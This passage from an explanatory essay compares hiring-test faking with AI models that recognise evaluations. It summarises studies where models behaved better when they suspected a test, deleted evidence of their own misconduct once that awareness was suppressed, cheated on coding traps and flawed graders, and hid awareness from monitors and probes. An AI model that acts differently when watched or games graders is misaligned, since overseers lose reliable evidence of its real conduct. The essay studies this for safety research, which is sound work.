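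Neither study gives much evidence about rare worst-case behavior. Contreras collected 100 replies per model, and even if all 100 were harmless, the true failure rate could still be 3 percent by the rule of three. The prompts were also ordinary and gave the models little opportunity to do serious harm. Kocielnik and colleagues studied acts common enough to vary within about 54 runs. The results are a good reason not to substitute a model's self-description for tests of its behavior, but they don't rule out that some other sign predicts rare misconduct.

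### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

A much larger comparison covers safety benchmarks instead of questionnaires. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran 192 models on eight benchmarks with more than 5,000 prompts in total. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. In their version, the chance that a model gives the safe or otherwise desired reply to a prompt is:

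P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level of the ability the benchmark measures, and b is the prompt's difficulty. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The parameter a measures how sharply the prompt separates models with ability just above b from those just below it.

A single factor explained only 47 percent of the differences between models on the eight benchmarks and fitted the data poorly, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure one general kind of safety. Three factors explained 77 percent, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

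Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward a model for refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other and at around -0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its score on the first two by refusing more requests of all kinds.

These correlations are between tests, so they are concurrent evidence. A good score on one benchmark can be a poor guide to the score on another, which makes it harder to believe that any single benchmark predicts every kind of misbehavior in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that as few as ten well-chosen prompts could often estimate a benchmark's full score, but they note that this does not show that the benchmark predicts safety after release.

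The method is also designed for ranking models and tends to discard evidence about rare behavior. A prompt's contribution to the estimate of θ is a² × P × (1 − P), which is highest when a model passes half the time. If a equals 1, that maximum is 0.25, while a prompt that the model passes 99.9 percent of the time contributes about 0.001, or 1/250 as much. A generally safe model might do something terrible on prompts like the latter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped prompts on which every model got the same result, because those prompts can't help to rank models.

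They also collected only one reply to each prompt, at a setting that makes the model choose the most likely next word. This makes it practical to compare 192 models, but it misses any harmful reply that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

The 134 models in the factor analysis would be more useful if researchers could add a measure of conduct in real use. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.45 if the models were independent, which is much narrower than with 25 models. But the companies that run the models hold most of the records of real use. Even a strong correlation would only rank the models, without showing how often the best one fails.

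### Evidence from models that would fail

Unlike the employers in the theft studies, a developer can't responsibly release every model to find out whether the test was right. But there are other ways to observe models that would fail.

Developers save snapshots of a model throughout training, and the early ones have had little or no safety training. A developer could run its tests on all of them and have each snapshot reply to the same past conversations, without showing the replies to users. This would measure the conduct of models that would never pass a release review. It would also show how widely test scores vary before selection, which the correction formula requires.

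Snapshots may differ too much from one another, which would exaggerate a test's validity. If their scores have twice the spread of finished models' scores, a correlation of 0.28 among finished models will become 0.50 among snapshots. Comparing convicted felons with job applicants exaggerated the validity of integrity tests for the same reason. A developer needs to tell a safe finished model from a slightly unsafe one, which is much harder than telling a finished model from a half-trained one.

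Researchers can also build models with a known flaw and see whether a test detects it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did a simple version of this using only instructions. They told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made it look safer than usual. In some runs the instruction applied to every prompt, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

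A check for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones, flagged 90 percent of the runs limited to one category and 97 percent of those with a trigger. It flagged only 35 percent of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because these looked like normal runs by a stricter model. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to 94 to 97 percent for all three kinds of run.

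Experiments with planted flaws can measure a test's sensitivity because the researchers know which models are flawed, which is almost never possible with released models. They can't measure how common the flaw is in practice. The check for improbable patterns flagged 10 percent of normal models by design, so most of its flags would be false alarms if the flaw were rare. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to deceive could be harder to catch than models instructed to deceive.

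Limited internal use lets a developer observe a model in real conversations and tasks before the public has access. The developer can keep full records, stop the model quickly and learn how it behaves even if the developer later decides not to release it. If 5,000 employees each have 50 conversations a day for 20 working days, they produce 5 million, enough for about a 39 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. But employees use a model mostly for their own work, and few of them will ask it for help with a crime or turn to it in a mental health crisis. Internal use is therefore better evidence about how a model behaves as a coding assistant than about how it behaves with the public.

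## Experiments on faking: job applicants

Integrity and personality tests consist mostly of questions about oneself, and job applicants have a reason to distort their answers to look better. Psychologists call this distortion faking. It is a particular problem for predicting rare misconduct, because the people an employer most wants to keep out may have the most reason to fake.

### Three ways to measure faking

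In laboratory studies, people answer a questionnaire honestly and also as if they were the ideal applicant. This shows how much people can fake, but not how much they do fake when they want a job. Viswesvaran and Ones combined the results of such studies in 1999. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) reports results for people who answered both ways.

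Other researchers compare real applicants with people who already have a job or aren't seeking one. The stakes are real, but the groups' scores may differ for reasons other than faking, since some people who were hired will have since quit or been fired. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006) combined 33 such studies in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the scores were in each design.

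| Trait | Same people, instructed to fake | Applicants compared with non-applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.11 |

An average person told to fake would score at about the 81st percentile of honest conscientiousness scores. The average real applicant scored at about the 67th percentile of non-applicants. Applicants seem to exaggerate mainly the traits that most employers want. Birkeland and colleagues found a different pattern for jobs such as sales.

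The most direct way to measure faking is to test the same people with and without a job at stake. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, contacted people who had applied for a job and asked them to retake the test honestly. Between 30 and 50 percent had scored higher as applicants, depending on how large a difference counted as faking. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, combined 20 studies of this kind and found moderately higher scores when a job was at stake. The difference was larger when people took the test as applicants first. People who answer honestly first may try to stay consistent with those answers as applicants, which could hide some of the faking.

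Integrity tests can also be faked. In a 2000 meta-analysis, Alliger and Dwight found that people could substantially raise their scores on overt integrity tests when researchers told them to fake or coached them. Personality-based tests were harder to fake, which is unsurprising, since most applicants can guess what an employer wants to hear when an overt test asks about punishing theft. Most of these experiments gave people instructions, so the results probably overstate how much applicants fake on their own.

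### Whether faking harms prediction

Faking harms a test's validity only if some applicants fake more than others. If every applicant raised their score by the same amount, the ranking and the test's validity would stay the same.

Early studies disagreed about how much harm faking does. *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) reports a discussion among five former editors of the two main journals in the field. One of them, Michael Campion, had counted eight studies that found faking affected validity and ten that found it didn't. Another, John Hollenbeck, suspected that none of the 18 had found a statistically significant difference between two validities. Most single studies are too small to settle this, because telling a validity of 0.20 from one of 0.13 with reasonable reliability takes about 3,000 people in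 each group.

Researchers who think faking is harmless often cite studies that measure social desirability, the tendency to give flattering answers, with a separate scale. These studies find that removing its influence from personality scores hardly changes their validity. A 1996 meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss also found that social desirability scores had almost no correlation with job performance (0.01) or counterproductive behavior (-0.03).

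A correction like this could not change validity much even if the scale measured faking perfectly. Let r be the validity of the personality score and s its correlation with the faking scale. If faking is unrelated to performance, the validity after removing it is:

r / √(1 − s²)

When r is 0.20 and s is 0.43, validity rises only to 0.22. But validity would also stay almost unchanged if the scale failed to detect faking, so these studies can't show whether faking was harmless or the scale missed it.

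Newer meta-analyses avoid this problem by comparing the validity of the same kinds of test in honest and motivated groups. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, matched 80 pairs of samples. Validity in the motivated groups was between 64 and 72 percent of its honest level, depending on the trait. It also fell in the 25 pairs that involved real applicants. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, found a larger drop in matched studies, from 0.27 in low-stakes settings to 0.12 when a job was at stake. In unmatched studies the difference was smaller, with validities of 0.17 and 0.13. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but a loss of about a third seems more plausible than none.

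An experiment by Huber and colleagues suggests why faked answers keep some validity. They analyzed data from 652 online workers who reported their education and conduct at work, took a short test of emotional skill, and then filled in a personality questionnaire. On an ordinary questionnaire, the average validity was 0.15 both for honest answers and for answers from people told to fake. But the honest and faked scores correlated at only 0.32, so they largely measured different things. When they removed a general factor that ran through all the faked scores, validity fell from 0.15 to 0.01. They think this factor may reflect people's ideas of what a good employee is like. Knowing this may help someone do ordinary work well, but people who steal at work can know it too.

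### Who rises to the top

In *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) looked at who would get the job rather than at correlations. They tested 197 applicants and 73 employees of a property management company in a Colorado ski resort, mostly for jobs such as housekeeper and front desk clerk. Thirteen percent of applicants had extreme distortion scores, defined as at least three standard deviations above the employees' average.

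They then ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness. Seven of the top eight had extreme distortion scores, as did nine of the top 16. If the company had hired the top half, only 23 percent of the new staff would have had extreme scores.

The top group was small, and Rosse and colleagues had no data on how people performed once hired. Some high scorers may really have been unusually virtuous. Campion thinks many social desirability scales measure good qualities, which would make honest, conscientious people look like fakers.

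Faking can change who is hired even when scores still correlate with job performance. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 jobs, and their honest scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.30 with performance. Fifty of the applicants, who are no better or worse than the rest, fake their answers and raise their scores by two standard deviations.

| | Everyone honest | 50 people fake |
|---|---|---|
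| Correlation among all 1,000 applicants | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Fakers among the 50 people hired | none | about 26 |
| Average performance of those hired, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The correlation falls by less than the usual sampling error in a study of this size, because it covers all 1,000 people and 950 of them answered as before. But hiring depends only on the top 50 places, and fakers take about half of them, so the employer loses a quarter of the benefit of testing.

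### Choosing the best and rejecting the worst

In a 2003 experiment by Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton, volunteers filled in a questionnaire on achievement motivation and then did a performance task. Some had an incentive to look good on the questionnaire. Among high scorers, the questionnaire predicted performance less accurately in the group with an incentive than in the group without one. When the researchers simulated hiring only a small share of the volunteers, those with the incentive were more likely to be chosen, and the ones chosen performed worse on average than those chosen from the other group. This favors using such tests to reject the lowest scorers rather than to pick the highest.

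The example above supports that advice, because faking would change only about five of the rejections if the employer rejected the 100 lowest scorers instead of hiring the top 50. Hollenbeck also argues that a high score is ambiguous, since the person may be faking, whereas a low scorer is so low on the trait that they can't even fake it. An employer learns something useful when an applicant admits on an honesty test to having stolen $212 from past employers.

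The case for rejecting low scorers is weaker if the aim is to keep out rare bad actors, because it depends on them not faking more than other applicants. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, rejecting the worst-scoring tenth caught 31 of the 100 worst offenders when the correlation was 0.30. The next table shows what happens if those 100 fake more, using the two figures for conscientiousness from the meta-analyses.

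| Extra faking by the offenders | Offenders caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| 0.45 standard deviations | 17 |
| 0.89 standard deviations | 8 |

Rejecting a tenth of applicants at random would catch 10, so the test in the last row does slightly worse than chance. Neal Schmitt, another of the editors, cites research by McFarland and Ryan in which people low in integrity and conscientiousness faked more, but the correlations were fairly small. Rosse and colleagues suspected that extreme fakers would be dishonest in other ways too, but had no data on this. A high score therefore offers little reassurance about someone with a strong motive to hide, although a low score is a reason for concern.

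### Typical and maximum performance

Even an honest applicant may behave better during a test than afterward. In a 1988 study, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the typical and maximum performance of supermarket cashiers. For typical performance, they used checkout equipment's records of how fast and accurately the cashiers worked on ordinary shifts. For maximum performance, they asked the same cashiers to process a standard set of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. The two measures were only weakly related, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on ordinary shifts.

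Maximum performance occurs when people know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. A hiring test usually meets all these conditions. This is acceptable for a skill such as typing, because nobody can type faster than they are able to. However, Robert Dipboye, another of the editors, points out that answers to questions about what people typically do are accurate only if applicants are willing to disclose it.

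Applicants may also answer such questions by describing themselves at their best. *Would-do, could-do, and should-do*, a thesis on personality tests, describes this as an overlooked strategy. Someone who is often late but can be very dependable when it matters may claim to be dependable without feeling dishonest.

The gap between typical and maximum performance matters more for misconduct than for speed, because almost anyone can refrain from stealing during a one-hour assessment. AI models can also act differently when they are being tested.

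### The editors and their critics

The five editors, who had reviewed more than 7,000 manuscripts between them, mostly regarded faking as a secondary problem. Their main complaint was that personality tests predict job performance poorly even without faking. Campion's review of 12 meta-analyses found a median validity of 0.10, or 0.18 after statistical corrections, compared with 0.20 and 0.40 for cognitive ability tests. Morgeson and colleagues concluded that employers should reconsider using published self-report tests and researchers should look for other ways to measure personality.

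Campion was also skeptical of the evidence for integrity tests. He recalled a test publisher who phoned to ask about the results of his company's validation study but wanted to hear only about the significant correlations.

The editors disagreed about whether faking is bad. Kevin Murphy said that saying what you ought to say is usually called "civilization", and he worried more about applicants who couldn't do it. Hollenbeck noted that Disney employees have to look cheerful every day. Rosse and colleagues accept that a talent for giving the desired answer may help in jobs with brief customer contact, but think it could be harmful in an auditor. The near-zero correlation between social desirability and job performance also counts against the idea that faking is a generally useful skill.

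Two replies in 2007 defended personality tests. Ones, Dilchert, Viswesvaran and Judge argued that the editors had understated validity, partly because combinations of traits predict better than single traits. Tett and Christiansen objected that averaging across all jobs mixes traits that matter for a job with traits that don't, and can hide strong relationships in particular settings. They didn't regard faking as harmless, though. Both later worked on the meta-analysis by Loy and colleagues, which found that validity was lower when a job was at stake.

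The defenders have a good case in ordinary hiring, where a test with modest validity can improve results over many decisions. Their argument applies less to theft, which even integrity tests predict only weakly.

### Countermeasures

Employers have tried to catch fakers with lie scales, which include the social desirability scales described above. Rosse and colleagues subtracted each applicant's distortion score from their conscientiousness score and ranked the applicants again. The number of extreme distorters in the top eight fell from seven to four, and the new top applicant had been 14th. The correction changed who would be hired, but the study couldn't show that the new group would perform better. In a later simulation, Schmitt and Oswald found that removing apparent fakers made little difference to average performance.

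Schmitt and Campion prefer questions that nobody can truthfully answer yes to. An employer might ask applicants for a programming job about their experience with "Exit", a language that doesn't exist. Claiming experience with several invented languages is hard to explain as an honest mistake, although Campion warns that careless people may tick the box too. The method also misses anyone who lies only about things an employer can't check, such as past thefts.

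Warnings that the employer can detect false answers are easy to give and might deter some applicants. Mueller-Hanson (2002) suggests that changing people's beliefs about whether they can fake, and whether faking is acceptable, may prevent it. But attempts to reduce faking have a mixed record overall. Campion found ten studies of methods for reducing it, of which three reported some success, two had mixed results, two had little success and three only offered recommendations. A warning could even make the problem worse if it makes honest applicants more modest while determined liars ignore it.

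Forced-choice questions make faking harder by asking applicants to choose between statements that sound equally good, such as one about being organized and one about staying calm. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, instructions to fake raised scores on average by 0.81 standard deviations on the ordinary questionnaire, but by only about 0.28 on the forced-choice versions. But validity didn't improve. When people faked, it was 0.09 and 0.14 on two forced-choice versions and 0.15 on the ordinary questionnaire, and the differences were not statistically significant. People also faked more selectively, raising their scores for cooperativeness while their scores for sensitivity fell.

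Hollenbeck got a similar result with a forced-choice test for business school applicants. Average conscientiousness scores fell by about half a standard deviation, which suggests less faking, but the test predicted grades no better than the usual version. A journal rejected the study because the method hadn't solved the faking problem. The journal's standard seems right for an employer worried about rare misconduct, since lower scores are useful only if they help identify the people who will later do harm.

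Murphy would rather ask an applicant's coworkers. Huber and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which ratings by other people predicted performance substantially better than self-reports. Coworkers have seen the applicant's typical behavior over months or years, and the applicant can't change their answers. But they are less likely to know about a theft that the applicant hid from them.

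## Experiments on faking: AI models that recognize tests

Unlike job applicants, an AI model may not recognize when it is being tested, so researchers who study faking by models have to separate three questions: whether the model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it considers this unprompted, and whether it acts differently as a result.

Only a difference in conduct makes a test misleading. Let t be the share of test runs that a model recognizes as tests, u the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests, and d the share of its misbehavior that this belief prevents. If tests and real use are otherwise alike, the test result is too low by a factor of:

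(1 − u × d) / (1 − t × d)

Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tests, mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, and never misbehaves when it believes it is in a test. Its rate of misbehavior in real conversations is then 9.5 times its rate in tests. If the belief prevents only half of the misbehavior, the real rate is about 1.8 times the test rate. If the belief prevents none, the two rates are equal, no matter how often the model recognizes tests.

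### Recognition and unprompted reasoning

In work published in July 2026, Williams and colleagues measured test recognition and unprompted reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, deployment simulations and six groups of traditional tests. Two groups were alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The other four measured skills such as coding and mathematics.

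The researchers checked whether the model could recognize a test by giving each full transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. They credit this measure to Needham and colleagues (2025), whose *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* showed that leading models can tell the two kinds of transcript apart much better than chance.

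The researchers used monitors to check the model's reasoning for unprompted thoughts about testing. One monitor looked for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment. Another looked for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
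| Metagaming, all tests | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |
| Metagaming, alignment tests only | 62–76% | 0.12% |
| Stated awareness, alignment tests only | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

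A detector that answers a direct question about a finished transcript shows only that the transcript contains clues. GPT-5.2 may not have noticed them while it was working. The much lower rates of stated awareness are consistent with that, but the model may also have noticed the clues and not mentioned them.

On all three measures, the deployment simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations. Simulation therefore largely removes this problem for ordinary behavior. The problem is worst in alignment tests, which developers rely on to look for rare and serious acts. Williams and colleagues also found that reasoning about tests and oversight seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulations.

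### Clues in the task and in the environment

A model can recognize a test from the task or from the environment, meaning the simulated users, files and tools around the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether models would sabotage safety research, working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to do its job badly on purpose, while another model simulated the users and tools.

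Souly and colleagues also summarized ordinary tasks from logs of their own staff working with a coding assistant, and ran them through the same simulated environment. They showed models one real transcript and one simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. When the simulated transcript contained a sabotage scenario instead of an ordinary task, models identified it with high accuracy, often citing the high stakes and the sensitive subject. The simulated environment was convincing with ordinary tasks, so the sabotage scenario itself must have revealed the test.

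OpenAI also built a convincing environment. Williams and colleagues had one model simulate the results of tool calls in coding work and another try to tell real endings from simulated ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, about as good as possible, once the simulator had the original conversation, the matching code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

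Clues in the task are harder to remove, because a chance to sabotage safety research is unusual. Souly and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems, because the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, so the test would still represent its behavior. But this argument depends on such tasks staying unusual. If companies routinely gave models sensitive research, a model might stop suspecting that the real tasks are tests.

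The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every one in the sample a false alarm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. Souly and colleagues did not measure whether these suspicions changed the models' behavior, and they note that a model might sabotage research only under conditions they didn't test.

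### Recognition that a model does not state

A newer AI model can mention being tested less often than its predecessor even though it recognizes more tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK institute's results for two successive Claude models. When testers asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness had declined.

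Researchers can also look for signs that a model recognizes a test in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six openly available models with a probe, a simple measure of where a model's activations lie between "talking to a real user" and "talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer in each model, the probe scored above 0.7 at telling test prompts from real ones, on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs, where 0.5 is guessing.

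The correlation between the probe's score and a model's stated awareness of being tested stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a direction chosen at random. At least 93.9 percent of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. Either the models often recognized tests without mentioning it, or the probe was picking up something else that distinguishes test prompts from chat.

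To check a probe properly, a researcher needs to know which prompts the model took for tests. To find out, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed most mentions of testing from the model's reasoning. The researchers then used the symbol to label answers where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so.

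Donnelly and colleagues tested three kinds of detector that predict the symbol from the model's activations. The best version of each kind had median accuracies of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively, across four sets of prompts, and all three were close to chance on at least one set. They conclude that none is reliable yet, even though this model relied on conspicuous clues.

The symbol appeared mostly in answers to exam-like prompts. It was in nearly all answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions, but in only 5 percent of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench and almost never in staged scenarios with tools. It was also slightly less common on prompts where the original model had remarked that the request seemed to have a suspicious purpose. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can recognize exams than that they can recognize tests meant to elicit bad behavior.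 It also measured only the use of a trained symbol, not harmful conduct.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so developers can't count on written reasoning to show whether a model has recognized a test.

### Suppressing recognition

The most direct way to find out whether recognition changes conduct is to change the recognition and see what happens. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, describes experiments of this kind:

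1. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that seems to represent testing. One method is to feed the model two contrasting sentences, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real, and subtract one set of activations from the other.
2. They push the activations away from that direction while the model works through a test.
3. They count how often the model now states that it is in a test, and how often it misbehaves.

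Anthropic tried 14 such directions. The results depended on the test.

| Test | Stated awareness, normally | Misbehavior, normally | Misbehavior, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In one staged temptation, the model found company emails about its own misconduct and could delete the evidence before an inspection. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed one direction, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognizing a test can affect the model's behavior even when it doesn't say so, although the suppression may also have damaged its reasoning.

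Pushing the model along ten random directions produced no misbehavior in the staged temptations, so a strong disturbance alone does not explain the increase. But 8–9 percent is the highest of 14 results, most of which were between 0 and 5 percent, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate an effect. The sabotage result is weaker still, because one or two extra cases could easily be chance. By the rule of three, finding no sabotage in 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of 6 percent.

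Even with suppression, the final Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the staged temptations and over 40 percent of the sabotage tests. Suppression had a larger effect on a snapshot from earlier in Sonnet 4.5's training, and in some cases it raised the snapshot's rate of misbehavior on the staged temptations above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explained part of the improvement during training, and that the model's behavior had also improved in other ways.

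Later results also varied with the type of misconduct. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes that model's system card, which reported "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehavior when the model's awareness of being tested was suppressed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model describes a moderate effect of awareness, mainly on whether the model cooperates with misuse. Anthropic ran most of its important tests both with and without suppression.

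*Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarizes a similar pattern for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Suppression made the model more cooperative with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Deception may be more sensitive to suppression in other models, since it reportedly increased more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

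By November 2026 Anthropic was also checking whether recognizing a test had influenced particular decisions. LessWrong user cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator model with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript from a behavioral audit, and a judge model scored whether a belief about testing had shaped a real choice. That was the case in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, so recognition may have changed many of them only slightly.

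### What else suppression disturbs

These experiments rely on the assumption that suppressing the direction changes only the model's belief about whether it is being tested. But the direction might also represent caution or a tendency to refuse. If so, suppressing it would cause misbehavior directly, whatever the model believed.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found a large overlap of this kind in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They identified the 5,000 neurons (individual units inside the network) whose activity differed most between passages where the model talked about being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They then fixed each neuron's activity at its average from the other passages. Across four models and several benchmarks, stated awareness fell from a range of 12.6 to 51.8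 percent to at most 1.4 percent. In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell.

Feng and colleagues estimate that only 4 to 10 percent of the drop in refusals occurred because the model stopped telling itself that it was in a test. Refusals also fell in runs where it had never mentioned a test. The researchers then repeated the experiment while preserving the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal. About half of the lost refusals came back, while stated awareness stayed low, so roughly half of the drop came from disturbing refusal directly. The rest could reflect unstated awareness or some further overlap with refusal.

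Anthropic considered this possibility for Sonnet 4.5 and couldn't rule it out, but thought it less likely because the contrasting sentences it used did not mention good or bad behavior. The QwQ-32B result weakens this argument. Feng and colleagues also selected their neurons using passages about testing, and they still found the overlap, though only 3 of the 147 passages contained explicit words of refusal. Anthropic's experiment with random directions doesn't rule out the possibility either, because a random direction is unlikely to represent caution.

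Suppression can also make the effect of recognition look too small. If the suppression is weak, the model may still recognize the test. If it is strong, it can make the model's output useless. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some settings, and Anthropic had to tune the strength by hand and discard garbled transcripts. The 8–9 percent figure for Sonnet 4.5 could therefore be too high or too low.

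A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test is not necessarily scheming. Anthropic points out that recognizing the test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even then, the test result would be too favorable.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

Instead of changing the model's activations, researchers can add a sentence to the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers, and reran one task with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. The note greatly reduced bias in almost all the models tested. Without it, most of them had shown little or no clear sign of knowing they were being tested, so a model that rarely mentions being tested may still behave differently when it recognizes a test.

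In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) tried a similar line on two of Anthropic's models in a programming environment with a tempting shortcut. The models were told that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs, down from 34 percent without it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53 percent, down from 57 percent. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

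Fable 5.2 had also cheated in only about 10 percent of runs on peralice's wider set of such traps, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice thinks the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often. If so, Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on the traps mainly shows that it recognizes them.

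Besides changing the model's belief, a line saying that someone is measuring behavior implies that good behavior is wanted, and a model might act on that implication whether or not it believed the claim. A fairer comparison would include an instruction to behave well that doesn't mention a test.

Telling a model instead that the situation is real may make it suspect a test, because real users seldom say that they are real. Even if the model believes the assurance, it may still expect someone to be checking. The table shows how much the wording mattered for the model that Donnelly and colleagues built. It gives the share of the model's answers that contained the § symbol under four versions of its standing instructions.

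| Prompts | No claim about testing | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

Telling the model that it was in deployment hardly changed its answers to the exam questions, but telling it that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the symbol. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the model did not treat deployment and evaluation as opposites, since a company can also evaluate a model that is already in use. A tester who wrote only "this is a real deployment" and saw no change might wrongly conclude that awareness of being tested has no effect. However, the strong effect of "not an evaluation" may occur only in a model trained to produce a symbol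 during evaluations.

### The case that awareness changes little

Many results suggest that models often recognize a test and behave the same anyway. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models had, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but this awareness had shown "only modest behavioral effects". Suppressing such awareness produced no financial crimes in Sonnet 4.5, and Fable 5.1 cheated almost as often when peralice told it it was in a benchmark. Souly and colleagues saw models mention a possible test and then reason confidently as if the situation were real.

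Anthropic is also trying to achieve this. According to cheema, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave lets them point out a suspected test, but asks them to act consistently and as if the consequences may be real. If training succeeds, the models' awareness of tests will be harmless however common it becomes.

Developers have not always trusted that test recognition is harmless. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, where Anthropic declined to publish full results from tests of blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it recognized all three scenarios, so the company did not trust that its behavior in them represented what it would do in a real emergency. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge another model's alignment for the same reason.

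There is fairly good evidence that the effects are small for common behaviors in particular models. That evidence can't safely be applied to other models, as the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests, or to other kinds of misconduct.

### A small average effect and a large effect in the tail

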